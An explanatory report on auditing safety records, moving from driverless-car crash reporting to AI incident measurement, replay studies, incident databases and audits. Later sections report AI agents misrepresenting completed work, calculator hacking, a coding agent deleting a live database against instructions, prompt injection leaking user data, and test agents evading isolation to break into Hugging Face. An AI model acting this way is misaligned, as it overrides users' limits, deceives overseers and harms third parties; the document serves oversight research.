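Even when reported with mileage, disengagements are a poor measure of danger. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells its drivers to wait, and it may well have fewer crashes. Publishing a ranking by disengagements would also give companies a reason to discourage their drivers from intervening.

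### Counts, rates and roads

Suppose operator A reports 30 crashes and operator B reports 12. A looks worse until a reader learns how far each operator drove.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 30 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3 | 6 |
| City crashes | 12 | 12 |
| City miles | 1 million | 2 million |
| City crashes per million miles | 12 | 6 |

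A had 2.5 times as many crashes as B, but B's crash rate was twice A's. The difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be. If the two were equally safe, B would still have at least 12 of the 42 crashes about 4% of the time.

The order reverses again in the last three rows. A did 90% of its driving on motorways, where it had only 18 crashes in 9 million miles, while B drove only in the city. On city streets, A crashes twice as often as B, so B is the better choice for a city taxi. Each figure is correct, but a reader who knows only the total mileage would choose A because its overall crash rate is lower.

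### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024) reports that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

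Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. Its verbal summary also omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise tried to show officials a video, but Legal Newsline reports that technical problems spoiled the presentation and that footage later showed the dragging.

California's DMV had a similar dispute with Cruise. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed its officials ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

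In September 2024, about a year after the crash, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice charged the company with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lasts three years according to Claims Journal (2024), prosecutors hold off while Cruise meets set conditions, including cooperating with investigators and sending prosecutors annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* says that officials gave Cruise credit for a prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

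The case shows that a duty to report does not by itself ensure a complete record. Cruise filed a report, so a researcher counting its crashes would have had the right number. But the report omitted the car's most alarming behaviour, which was to start moving again with a person underneath it. An engineer reading it would have looked for ways to avoid or soften the first impact and missed the need to detect someone under the car.

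Police and witnesses could establish that a serious crash had happened, but the car's own video was the decisive evidence because it showed what the car did second by second. A regulator without access to the company's recordings might have taken much longer to discover the omission. The two fines total only $2 million, and losing its California permits probably harmed Cruise more.

### Tesla's late and redacted reports

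NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) records that on August 19, 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting. According to its opening summary, Tesla had submitted numerous reports of crashes that happened several months or more earlier, although the version of the order then in force required most of them to be reported within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

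If Tesla is right about the cause, the delay was not deliberate, but the database still undercounted recent Tesla crashes for months. A count by filing date would later have shown a false surge.

NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter with two versions, dated September 25 and October 10. Each version has an attached list of more than 120 reports that may have been filed late. NHTSA could find these by comparing each crash date with the filing date, but it would need other sources to find a crash that Tesla never reported, because that crash would not be in the database.

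NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes involving Autopilot or its more advanced Full Self-Driving system, and that Tesla had not passed those reports on. In the September version of its information request, the agency asked for a list of every reportable crash of this kind. In the October 10 version, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it did not repeat that request, but asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits that its own vehicle data do not support. Citing a newspaper article, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people.

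The question about unsupported complaints is probably the most important. The order requires a report even when an allegation is unverified. If Tesla reported only the crashes that its own data confirmed, a fault in that data would keep a crash out of the reports and give Tesla a reason to dismiss the customer's complaint.

NHTSA also asked for a history of outages affecting Tesla's reporting since August 2021 and for details of faulty communication parts in the cars. It asked whether Tesla had finished searching the older data that its systems had failed to process. Tesla had until November 21, 2025, to reply.

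The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) described it as still open on September 1. NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings, so Tesla's explanation remains unconfirmed.

The penalty for failing to report on time is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each late report counted as a separate violation, 100 reports that were each 50 days late would reach the maximum.

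Even reports filed on time may give the public little information. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written narrative. It tells them to keep these claims as narrow as possible. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

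Tesla supplies about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert notes that its systems probably drive more miles than any other carmaker's, so the count alone does not show that they are more dangerous. He is more worried that the monthly number keeps reaching new highs. Without monthly mileage, readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from more driving. Tesla also repaired its data collection, which could have increased the number of crashes it detects.

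Lambert and his colleagues at Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, try to work out what happened by matching Tesla's reports with local news. The public version of a report still gives the city, state, month, time, vehicle and speed. The reporters convert the time to the local time zone and look for a fatal crash that fits.

One match is a crash in Clute, Texas, in May 2026 that killed a 23-year-old driver. According to OhMyGeek!'s summary, police had suggested a medical emergency and mentioned neither Tesla's driver assistance nor the car's speed. Tesla reported that the system was on shortly before the crash and that the car was travelling at 104 miles per hour. The two records together give a much fuller account than either alone, but they do not show whether the system caused the crash. The redacted narrative might help to settle that.

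The method works best for deaths, which local journalists usually cover. A crash that broke someone's arm may never make the news, so the matched cases are an unrepresentative sample of Tesla's reports. They are useful for checking individual reports, but not for estimating how often Tesla leaves something out.

### Waymo's crash rates and insurance claims

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the distance its cars drive without a person at the wheel. Researchers can therefore calculate a crash rate, which they cannot do from NHTSA's reports alone. Lin and colleagues discuss an early study of Waymo's crash rate by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.14 million miles.

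*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the same group's work with data up to January 2025. The group took crashes from NHTSA's public reports and mileage from Waymo's website, and compared Waymo's crash rates with human rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas.

A study conducted entirely by Waymo employees found that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers did. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less common, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

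An outsider can repeat much of this study because the crash reports are public. Crash rates for human drivers are harder to estimate because people often do not report minor crashes to the police. Waymo must report even some small scrapes, so comparing all crashes would be unfair to Waymo. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are a better basis for comparison because fewer of them go unrecorded.

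Fifty-seven million miles is too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles. An operator would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower than that, by the 3/n rule for clean samples. Lin and colleagues similarly say that comparing severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

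Insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compares liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. The researchers came from Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Swiss Re based the human figures on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

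| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. A count of two is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so the real reduction could be as large as 99% or as small as 72%, which would still be a large improvement.

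A liability claim comes from someone who believes Waymo owes them money, and that person has a reason to file it whether or not Waymo wants a record of the crash. Claims are also better evidence of fault than crash reports are. If a human driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car, the crash may appear in NHTSA's data but will not usually lead to a successful claim against Waymo. The crash reports, however, include collisions for which nobody filed a claim.

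Waymo still controls some of the evidence, because it supplies the mileage and decides where and when its cars drive. An operator could also pay for minor damage directly and keep it out of the claims record. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the result, since Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage almost ninefold for its property-damage rate to equal the human one. A mismatch in driving conditions is a more plausible problem, because an operator can keep its cars off difficult roads and stop the service in bad weather, while many people still have to drive to work.

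Lin and colleagues cite the RAVE checklist, under which researchers should account for location, road type and operating conditions in such comparisons. They also want independent teams to repeat the Waymo work where possible. The two studies give fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have in similar places. They do not show that the same would be true in a city with very different roads or weather, or that another company's cars are equally safe.

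### What carries over to chatbots and agents

AI regulators could copy several parts of the crash rules. Under the 30-second rule, a company doesn't have to decide what caused a crash before reporting it. An equivalent for coding agents might require a report whenever a customer loses files within an hour of an agent working on them. Regulators could also adopt NHTSA's definition of notice, so that a credible complaint would be enough to start the reporting deadline. If public reports always gave the time of the event and the service affected, victims could compare them with their own records, as Electrek does with crashes.

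Harm from a chatbot is much harder to detect than a crash. Someone who receives bad medical advice may get worse without connecting the decline to the advice. If they go to hospital, the doctor may not ask about chatbots. Police do not routinely write a report, and insurers do not have decades of claims to use as a baseline. A study like the one with Swiss Re would be very difficult to do for medical advice, even if the developer cooperated.

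AI companies also seldom publish usable exposure data. Weekly user counts are not enough, because one person may ask for a recipe while another lets an agent work on a company's servers all night. Even a count of tasks would combine very different risks, much as total mileage combines motorways and city streets. Developers could publish separate counts for tasks in which an agent can delete files, spend money or contact outside systems. Readers would still lack a human benchmark for many failures, because nobody keeps national statistics on mistakes such as programmers accidentally deleting their employers' files.

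Agents that act on other people's systems are more like cars, because they can leave traces their developer does not control. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But a website owner who finds strange activity in a server log may have no way to tell which company's agent caused it, whereas a crashed car has an identification number that identifies its manufacturer.

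## Checking developer records from outside the company

People outside an AI company can check its records against conversations users have made public, user complaints and databases of reported incidents. They can also use the overlap between two lists of events to try to estimate how many events are on neither.

| Source | What it contains | What it misses | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
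| Public conversations | Chats that people agreed to share | Most private, business and agent use | Existence, and rough rates for ordinary chat |
| User reports | Problems that users noticed and reported | Unnoticed failures and satisfied users | Existence, and sudden changes worth investigating |
| Incident databases | Events that somebody made public | Events that nobody publicised | Existence, and a minimum count |
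| Two overlapping lists | Events on either list, and the overlap | Kinds of event that one list could never contain | A rough total, if the lists are independent |

### Replaying public conversations

Deployment simulation, in which a model writes new replies to real past conversations, normally requires the developer's own logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a study published by OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed.

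The researchers drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the rates of flagged replies with OpenAI's estimates from production, which used at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

In 95% of cases, the WildChat prediction was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the prediction is 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the production rate is probably between 2 and 220 per 100,000. The average error was a factor of 3.6, and predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.65.

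This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not nearly accurate enough to check a company's claim that it halved a failure rate. WildChat is somewhat more useful for ranking models. For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the models by their production rates and by their WildChat rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

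Old conversations can also be used to find out how a new model behaves. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in the WildChat test as in production, even though the conversations predated the model by more than a year.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. That would have been impossible if most predictions in the six categories, which supplied nearly a third of the total, had been that far off.

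WildChat contains few conversations that resemble an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The production data came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much rarer than in Codex, so the study provides little evidence of how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

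The validation required OpenAI's private production data, which is the biggest limitation for an independent auditor. Anyone can download WildChat and replay it, but only the developer can calculate how much the results differ from real use. Nobody has published the same comparison for Claude or Gemini, so the factor of 11 may not apply to them. OpenAI also ran the replays with its production safeguards. An outsider who sends the prompts through an API may reach a system with different filters, and the terms of service may restrict testing.

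Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on other companies' models. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those 11, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

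This strong agreement may only mean that both methods measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. The researchers acknowledge that possibility and also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking when they repeated it with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would have been a better test.

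### Collecting reports from users

Users see how the deployed system behaves with their own settings, files and history, which a replay cannot reveal. Dai and colleagues propose collecting users' experiences through "aggregated individual reporting". Anyone affected by a particular AI system could submit a report, an organisation would combine the reports over time, and a worrying pattern would lead to an investigation or a change. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

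Dai and colleagues use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of possible vaccine side effects in the United States, as one of their models. Health agencies look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner.

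A chatbot scheme could work in a similar way. Suppose users normally send 1,000 reports a week, of which 20 describe a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking their medication. In the week after an update, 80 reports describe this. If the reports are independent, chance alone would almost never produce that increase, so somebody should investigate. If users attach their conversations, a reviewer can confirm that the behaviour occurs.

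The 80 reports still don't give a rate. If one affected user in 10 sends a report, about 800 people experienced the problem that week, but if only one in 1,000 does, about 80,000 did. A newspaper article about the problem could also quadruple the reports without any change in the chatbot.

Dai and colleagues call such data "one-sided" because it comes only from people who think something went wrong. It leaves out satisfied users and people who were harmed without noticing. Some groups report more readily than others, and a coordinated campaign can flood the system with complaints.

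Social media posts have similar gaps. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for cases in which AI systems appeared to deceive people or pursue their own goals. People with the technical knowledge to recognise such behaviour are more likely to post about it, while professional programmers may be unable to share transcripts from work. The study concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can say how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

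Posts about a failure also spread more easily when it is funny or simple to demonstrate. GPT-4o's sycophancy fitted this description, and it affected many kinds of users at once. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues speculate that these long personal stories put less pressure on OpenAI than the many short posts about sycophancy, although they acknowledge that delusions are also harder to fix.

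The strengths of a reporting scheme depend on who runs it. A developer can compare complaints with its logs and recent updates and fix the system, but it can also keep an embarrassing pattern to itself. An independent organisation can publish what it finds, but it has less information and often struggles to get long-term funding. A large customer has some of the advantages of both. For example, a hospital that uses AI to write medical notes can compare doctors' complaints with the notes themselves and threaten to stop using the product.

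A standing panel of volunteers who shared all their conversations, including the uneventful ones, would provide the missing total needed to calculate a failure rate. That rate would cover only the volunteers, who might use AI quite differently from everyone else.

### How the AI Incident Database chooses its entries

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a public account, usually a news story, of an AI system's alleged role in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Editors review the submissions and group accounts of the same event into one entry.

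*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Each had between one and 58 reports. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds each. The most active were current or former editors. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how much time a few people have for submitting reports.

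The database seldom contains the developer's account of an event. Its editors began recording public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. News stories rarely explain a technical failure in detail, so an entry may be good evidence that an incident happened but poor evidence of its cause.

Editors also have to decide how many incidents an event represents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to many families being falsely accused of fraud. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, but an editor could reasonably have created one for every family. The same problem arises when one chatbot fault produces similar errors for thousands of users.

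### Why 362 incidents need not mean more risk than 233

The database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is a rise of 55%. Assuming the share of incidents reported did not change, the risk per use stayed the same if AI use also rose by 55%, and fell by 22% if use doubled.

The share of incidents reported probably changed too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Journalists write more about AI failures when the public is interested in AI, which raises the count. As AI becomes routine, individual failures become less newsworthy, which lowers it. The proposal suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the rise from 233 to 362 could understate a real increase in harm.

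The yearly figures are also provisional because editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Counting new entries instead doesn't solve this, since entries are numbered by when the editors added them, so the count measures the editors' output. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 108 new entries in the three months to January 2026, and Atherton's later roundup reports 148 from May to July.

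The kinds of AI behind the incidents have also changed. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify the database's entries. The Initiative has not yet validated these classifications systematically, so the exact share is uncertain. But the total number of incidents is a poor measure of any one kind of system, because a wave of deepfake scams can raise it even if chatbots and coding agents behave as before.

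Incident totals differ widely between databases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds incidents automatically in clusters of news articles, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The monitor counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.

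The gap can be even larger for a particular subject. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and 141 from AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection. The researchers removed duplicates, so these are not complete counts for each database. Still, a researcher who used only one of the three would get a very different idea of the size of the problem depending on which they chose.

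Entries within a database also vary enormously in how many cases they describe. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* includes a case study of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimated that these entries described two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

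Most of that increase probably comes from three composite entries, one of which used a statement by OpenAI about its users. If so, part of this outside count repeats a developer's own estimate and can't independently check it. The framework recommends choosing a specific harm, estimating how many people or conversations are exposed to it, and comparing the growth of the harm with the growth of exposure. Where the data are too poor to show even the order of magnitude, it advises giving no estimate.

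### Real harm and demonstrated weaknesses

General incident databases often don't record how an agent failed, such as whether an attacker was involved or whether a person approved the agent's actions. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records with this information. They began with 602 candidates from incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, news reports and other sources, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a quotation and a link to a source.

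A plain count of incidents would treat actual harm and a demonstration that harm is possible as equal. Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live company database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. Researchers also showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became known | Records | With actual harm |
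|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| A vulnerability reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this figure mostly reflects how many records of each type the registry contains. If security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities, the share would fall to about 27% without the agents becoming any safer.

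Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, harm was far more common with the most independent agents. The problem described above also explains this pattern, which could easily mislead a regulator. The table below groups the attacks and the failures without an attacker as "field events".

| Independence of the agent | Records | With actual harm | Field events | Field events with actual harm |
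|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 |
| A person approves important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 |

The type of disclosure accounts for much of the apparent link between autonomy and harm, including the almost sevenfold higher rate of harm for fully autonomous agents. Field events make up 56% of the records for these agents but only 8% of those for assistants, and at every level of independence, most field events involved harm. Autonomy may well make harm more likely, but the first two rows contain only nine field events, which is too few to estimate by how much.

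One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm. Excluding that site raises the share with actual harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the 10 largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree.

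The registry is more useful for finding gaps in developers' tests. InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Every case involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, such as agents that ran destructive commands on their own. A developer could report a perfect score on InjecAgent without having tested for any of those failures.

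### Developers' warnings and recorded harms

Incident records can also show whether developers warn about the right problems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face. A model card is a short document that describes a model and its intended uses. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

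The researchers used GPT-4o to categorize the risks in the remaining cards and compared them with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of risks mentioned in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

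Rao and colleagues conclude that developers overlook malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation. The conclusion is plausible, but the measured gap between catalogued risks and recorded incidents is unreliable. Language models made up 62% of the models behind the catalogued risks, and their developers have less reason to warn about deepfakes, while a large share of recorded incidents involve fake images, video or voices.

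The percentages for model cards also include repeated copies of the same text. The cards contain 37,401 mentions of risks, but only 3,588 remained after the researchers automatically removed duplicates. If a popular model's card warns about bias and thousands of people copy the card for their own versions of the model, that warning is counted thousands of times. Most of these developers also publish much shorter documents than the system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether those companies overlook malicious use.

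### Estimating what both lists miss

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many reappear in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of events. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that used it for cancer, tuberculosis and HIV. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several overlapping lists of incidents to estimate the number of unrecorded deaths at sea.

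Suppose a developer's list contains 60 events, an outside list contains 40, and 12 events are on both. If the outside list is a fair sample of all the events, the developer captured 12 out of 40, or 30%. Its 60 events are therefore about 30% of the total:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. The lists contain 88 different events between them, so about 112 are on neither.

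Even if every assumption holds, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for 12 out of 40 is about 18% to 45%, which puts the total between about 130 and 330.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an event more likely to appear on the other. Famous events break this assumption, because journalists write about them and companies feel obliged to acknowledge them. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared events were famous enough to reach both lists automatically. Of the less famous events, the developer listed 50 and outsiders listed 30, with two on both lists. The estimated total is then 50 × 30 / 2, or 750, plus the 10 famous events. This raises the estimate from 200 to 760 and lowers the developer's estimated capture rate from 30% to about 8%.

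Separating famous events from the rest reduces this error, but an overlap of two events is far too small for a precise estimate. Outsiders should also remove any event they learned about only from the developer. Suppose they learned about six of the 12 shared events only from the company's announcements. Removing those six leaves 34 events on the outside list and an overlap of six, so the estimate rises to 340.

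The opposite error occurs when some events could never appear on one of the lists. Suppose 30 of the developer's 60 events happened in internal tests that no outsider could observe. The other 30 give an estimate of 30 × 40 / 12 = 100 events in public use. The overlap doesn't show how many test events the developer missed, so the original figure of 200 has no clear meaning.

With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some dependence between them, but the estimate then depends on which kinds they assume. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied six methods to the same lists of soldiers deployed in the 1991 Gulf War who developed ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The estimates ranged from 40 to 53 cases. Diagnoses of a serious disease are much easier to define than AI incidents, so estimates of AI incidents would probably vary more.

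Reviewers also have to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same event. If they miss three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. If they wrongly match three extra pairs, it falls to 160.

AI incident records are hard to match because they differ so much. Jiao and colleagues note that the OECD monitor gives a full date for each incident, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC data give only a year. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also have different data fields. A company may withhold the customer's name, and an editor may combine a hundred similar failures into one entry. Before merging duplicates, Kumar and colleagues compared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match.

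Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues had overlapping sources, but they warn that the number of undisclosed events cannot be inferred from duplicate reports because the sources were not random samples. Applying the method to existing databases would probably give a misleadingly precise estimate.

A company could make the method more reliable by choosing one narrow kind of event and replacing the news-based list with a survey of randomly chosen customers, so that fame doesn't influence who is included. It might ask 5,000 customers whether its coding agent had deleted their files without permission in the past month, then check how many of the confirmed cases its own monitoring had detected. If customers reported 40 confirmed deletions and the company had detected 12 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 30%. The survey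 would still miss deletions that customers never noticed. If the company's monitoring also tends to miss those, its true detection rate would be lower than 30%.

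## Investigations with access to company records

An investigator who can read a company's raw logs can measure what others have to estimate. Few outsiders have had such access to an AI developer's logs. The most detailed example came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 records of what its agents had done.

### Checking a record in both directions

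An auditor can check a published entry against the raw logs. If a company reports that its agent deleted 40 files and stopped when the user objected, the auditor can open the log of that session, count the deletions and check the timing. Checking Cruise's crash report against the car's video would have revealed that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

Tracing entries back cannot reveal an event that the company never published. To test whether a record is complete, the auditor has to start with events known from another source, such as a customer's complaint or a victim's server log, and check whether each one appears in the record. Financial auditors also work in both directions, tracing recorded sales back to delivery notes to catch invented sales, and delivery notes forward into the accounts to catch unrecorded sales.

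A company's published incident reports can pass a check for accuracy but fail one for completeness. Suppose 80 incidents occur and the company publishes accurate reports of 20. Investigators who compared those 20 reports with the company's logs would find no errors. If they instead took a random sample of all 80 incidents and looked for each one in the published reports, they would find about three-quarters missing.

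The auditor should also re-grade some conversations to find out how often the company's grader is wrong. The auditor should draw these at random from everything in the logs, including conversations that the grader passed as harmless, and label them without seeing the company's labels. If the company picks 500 conversations instead, the auditor could agree with every label and still not know how accurate the other labels are. An auditor who samples suspicious conversations more heavily has to correct for that when calculating a rate.

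Auditors often have no independent list of events to trace into the incident record. They can create one by planting test events, such as an artificial log of an agent deleting files without permission, and then count how many the company records. If 45 of 60 planted events are recorded, the capture rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. If the record for the same period contains 30 real events, about 40 probably occurred, with a range of about 36 to 48 based on the interval for the capture rate.

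This estimate assumes that planted events are as hard to notice as real ones. If the agent in a planted session announced that it was breaking the rules, the session would be too easy to notice and the measured capture rate would be too high. Staff who know about the test may also be more careful than usual. The auditor should therefore plant events at irregular times, tell as few people as possible, and keep a private list of these events so the company can later remove them from its statistics.

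Auditors can also plant events at different points in the recording chain. A fake log entry tests whether monitoring detects the event and whether staff escalate it. A fake alert sent directly to on-call staff tests only their response. OpenAI's monitoring software raised two alerts in the weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a test of detection alone could have given a reassuring result.

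### How Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered the breach

The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal OpenAI test, not in public deployment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

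The breach is therefore strong evidence that these models can behave this way in a test, but it doesn't show how often customers' agents attack other companies. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model breaks into other systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's software in one passage of its technical report and to Codex's in another, so it is unclear which product the figure describes.

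The table shows the order in which the two companies found out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run in which agents are exchanging messages, and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find signs that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI takes the server offline. |
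| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the breach affected its data. |
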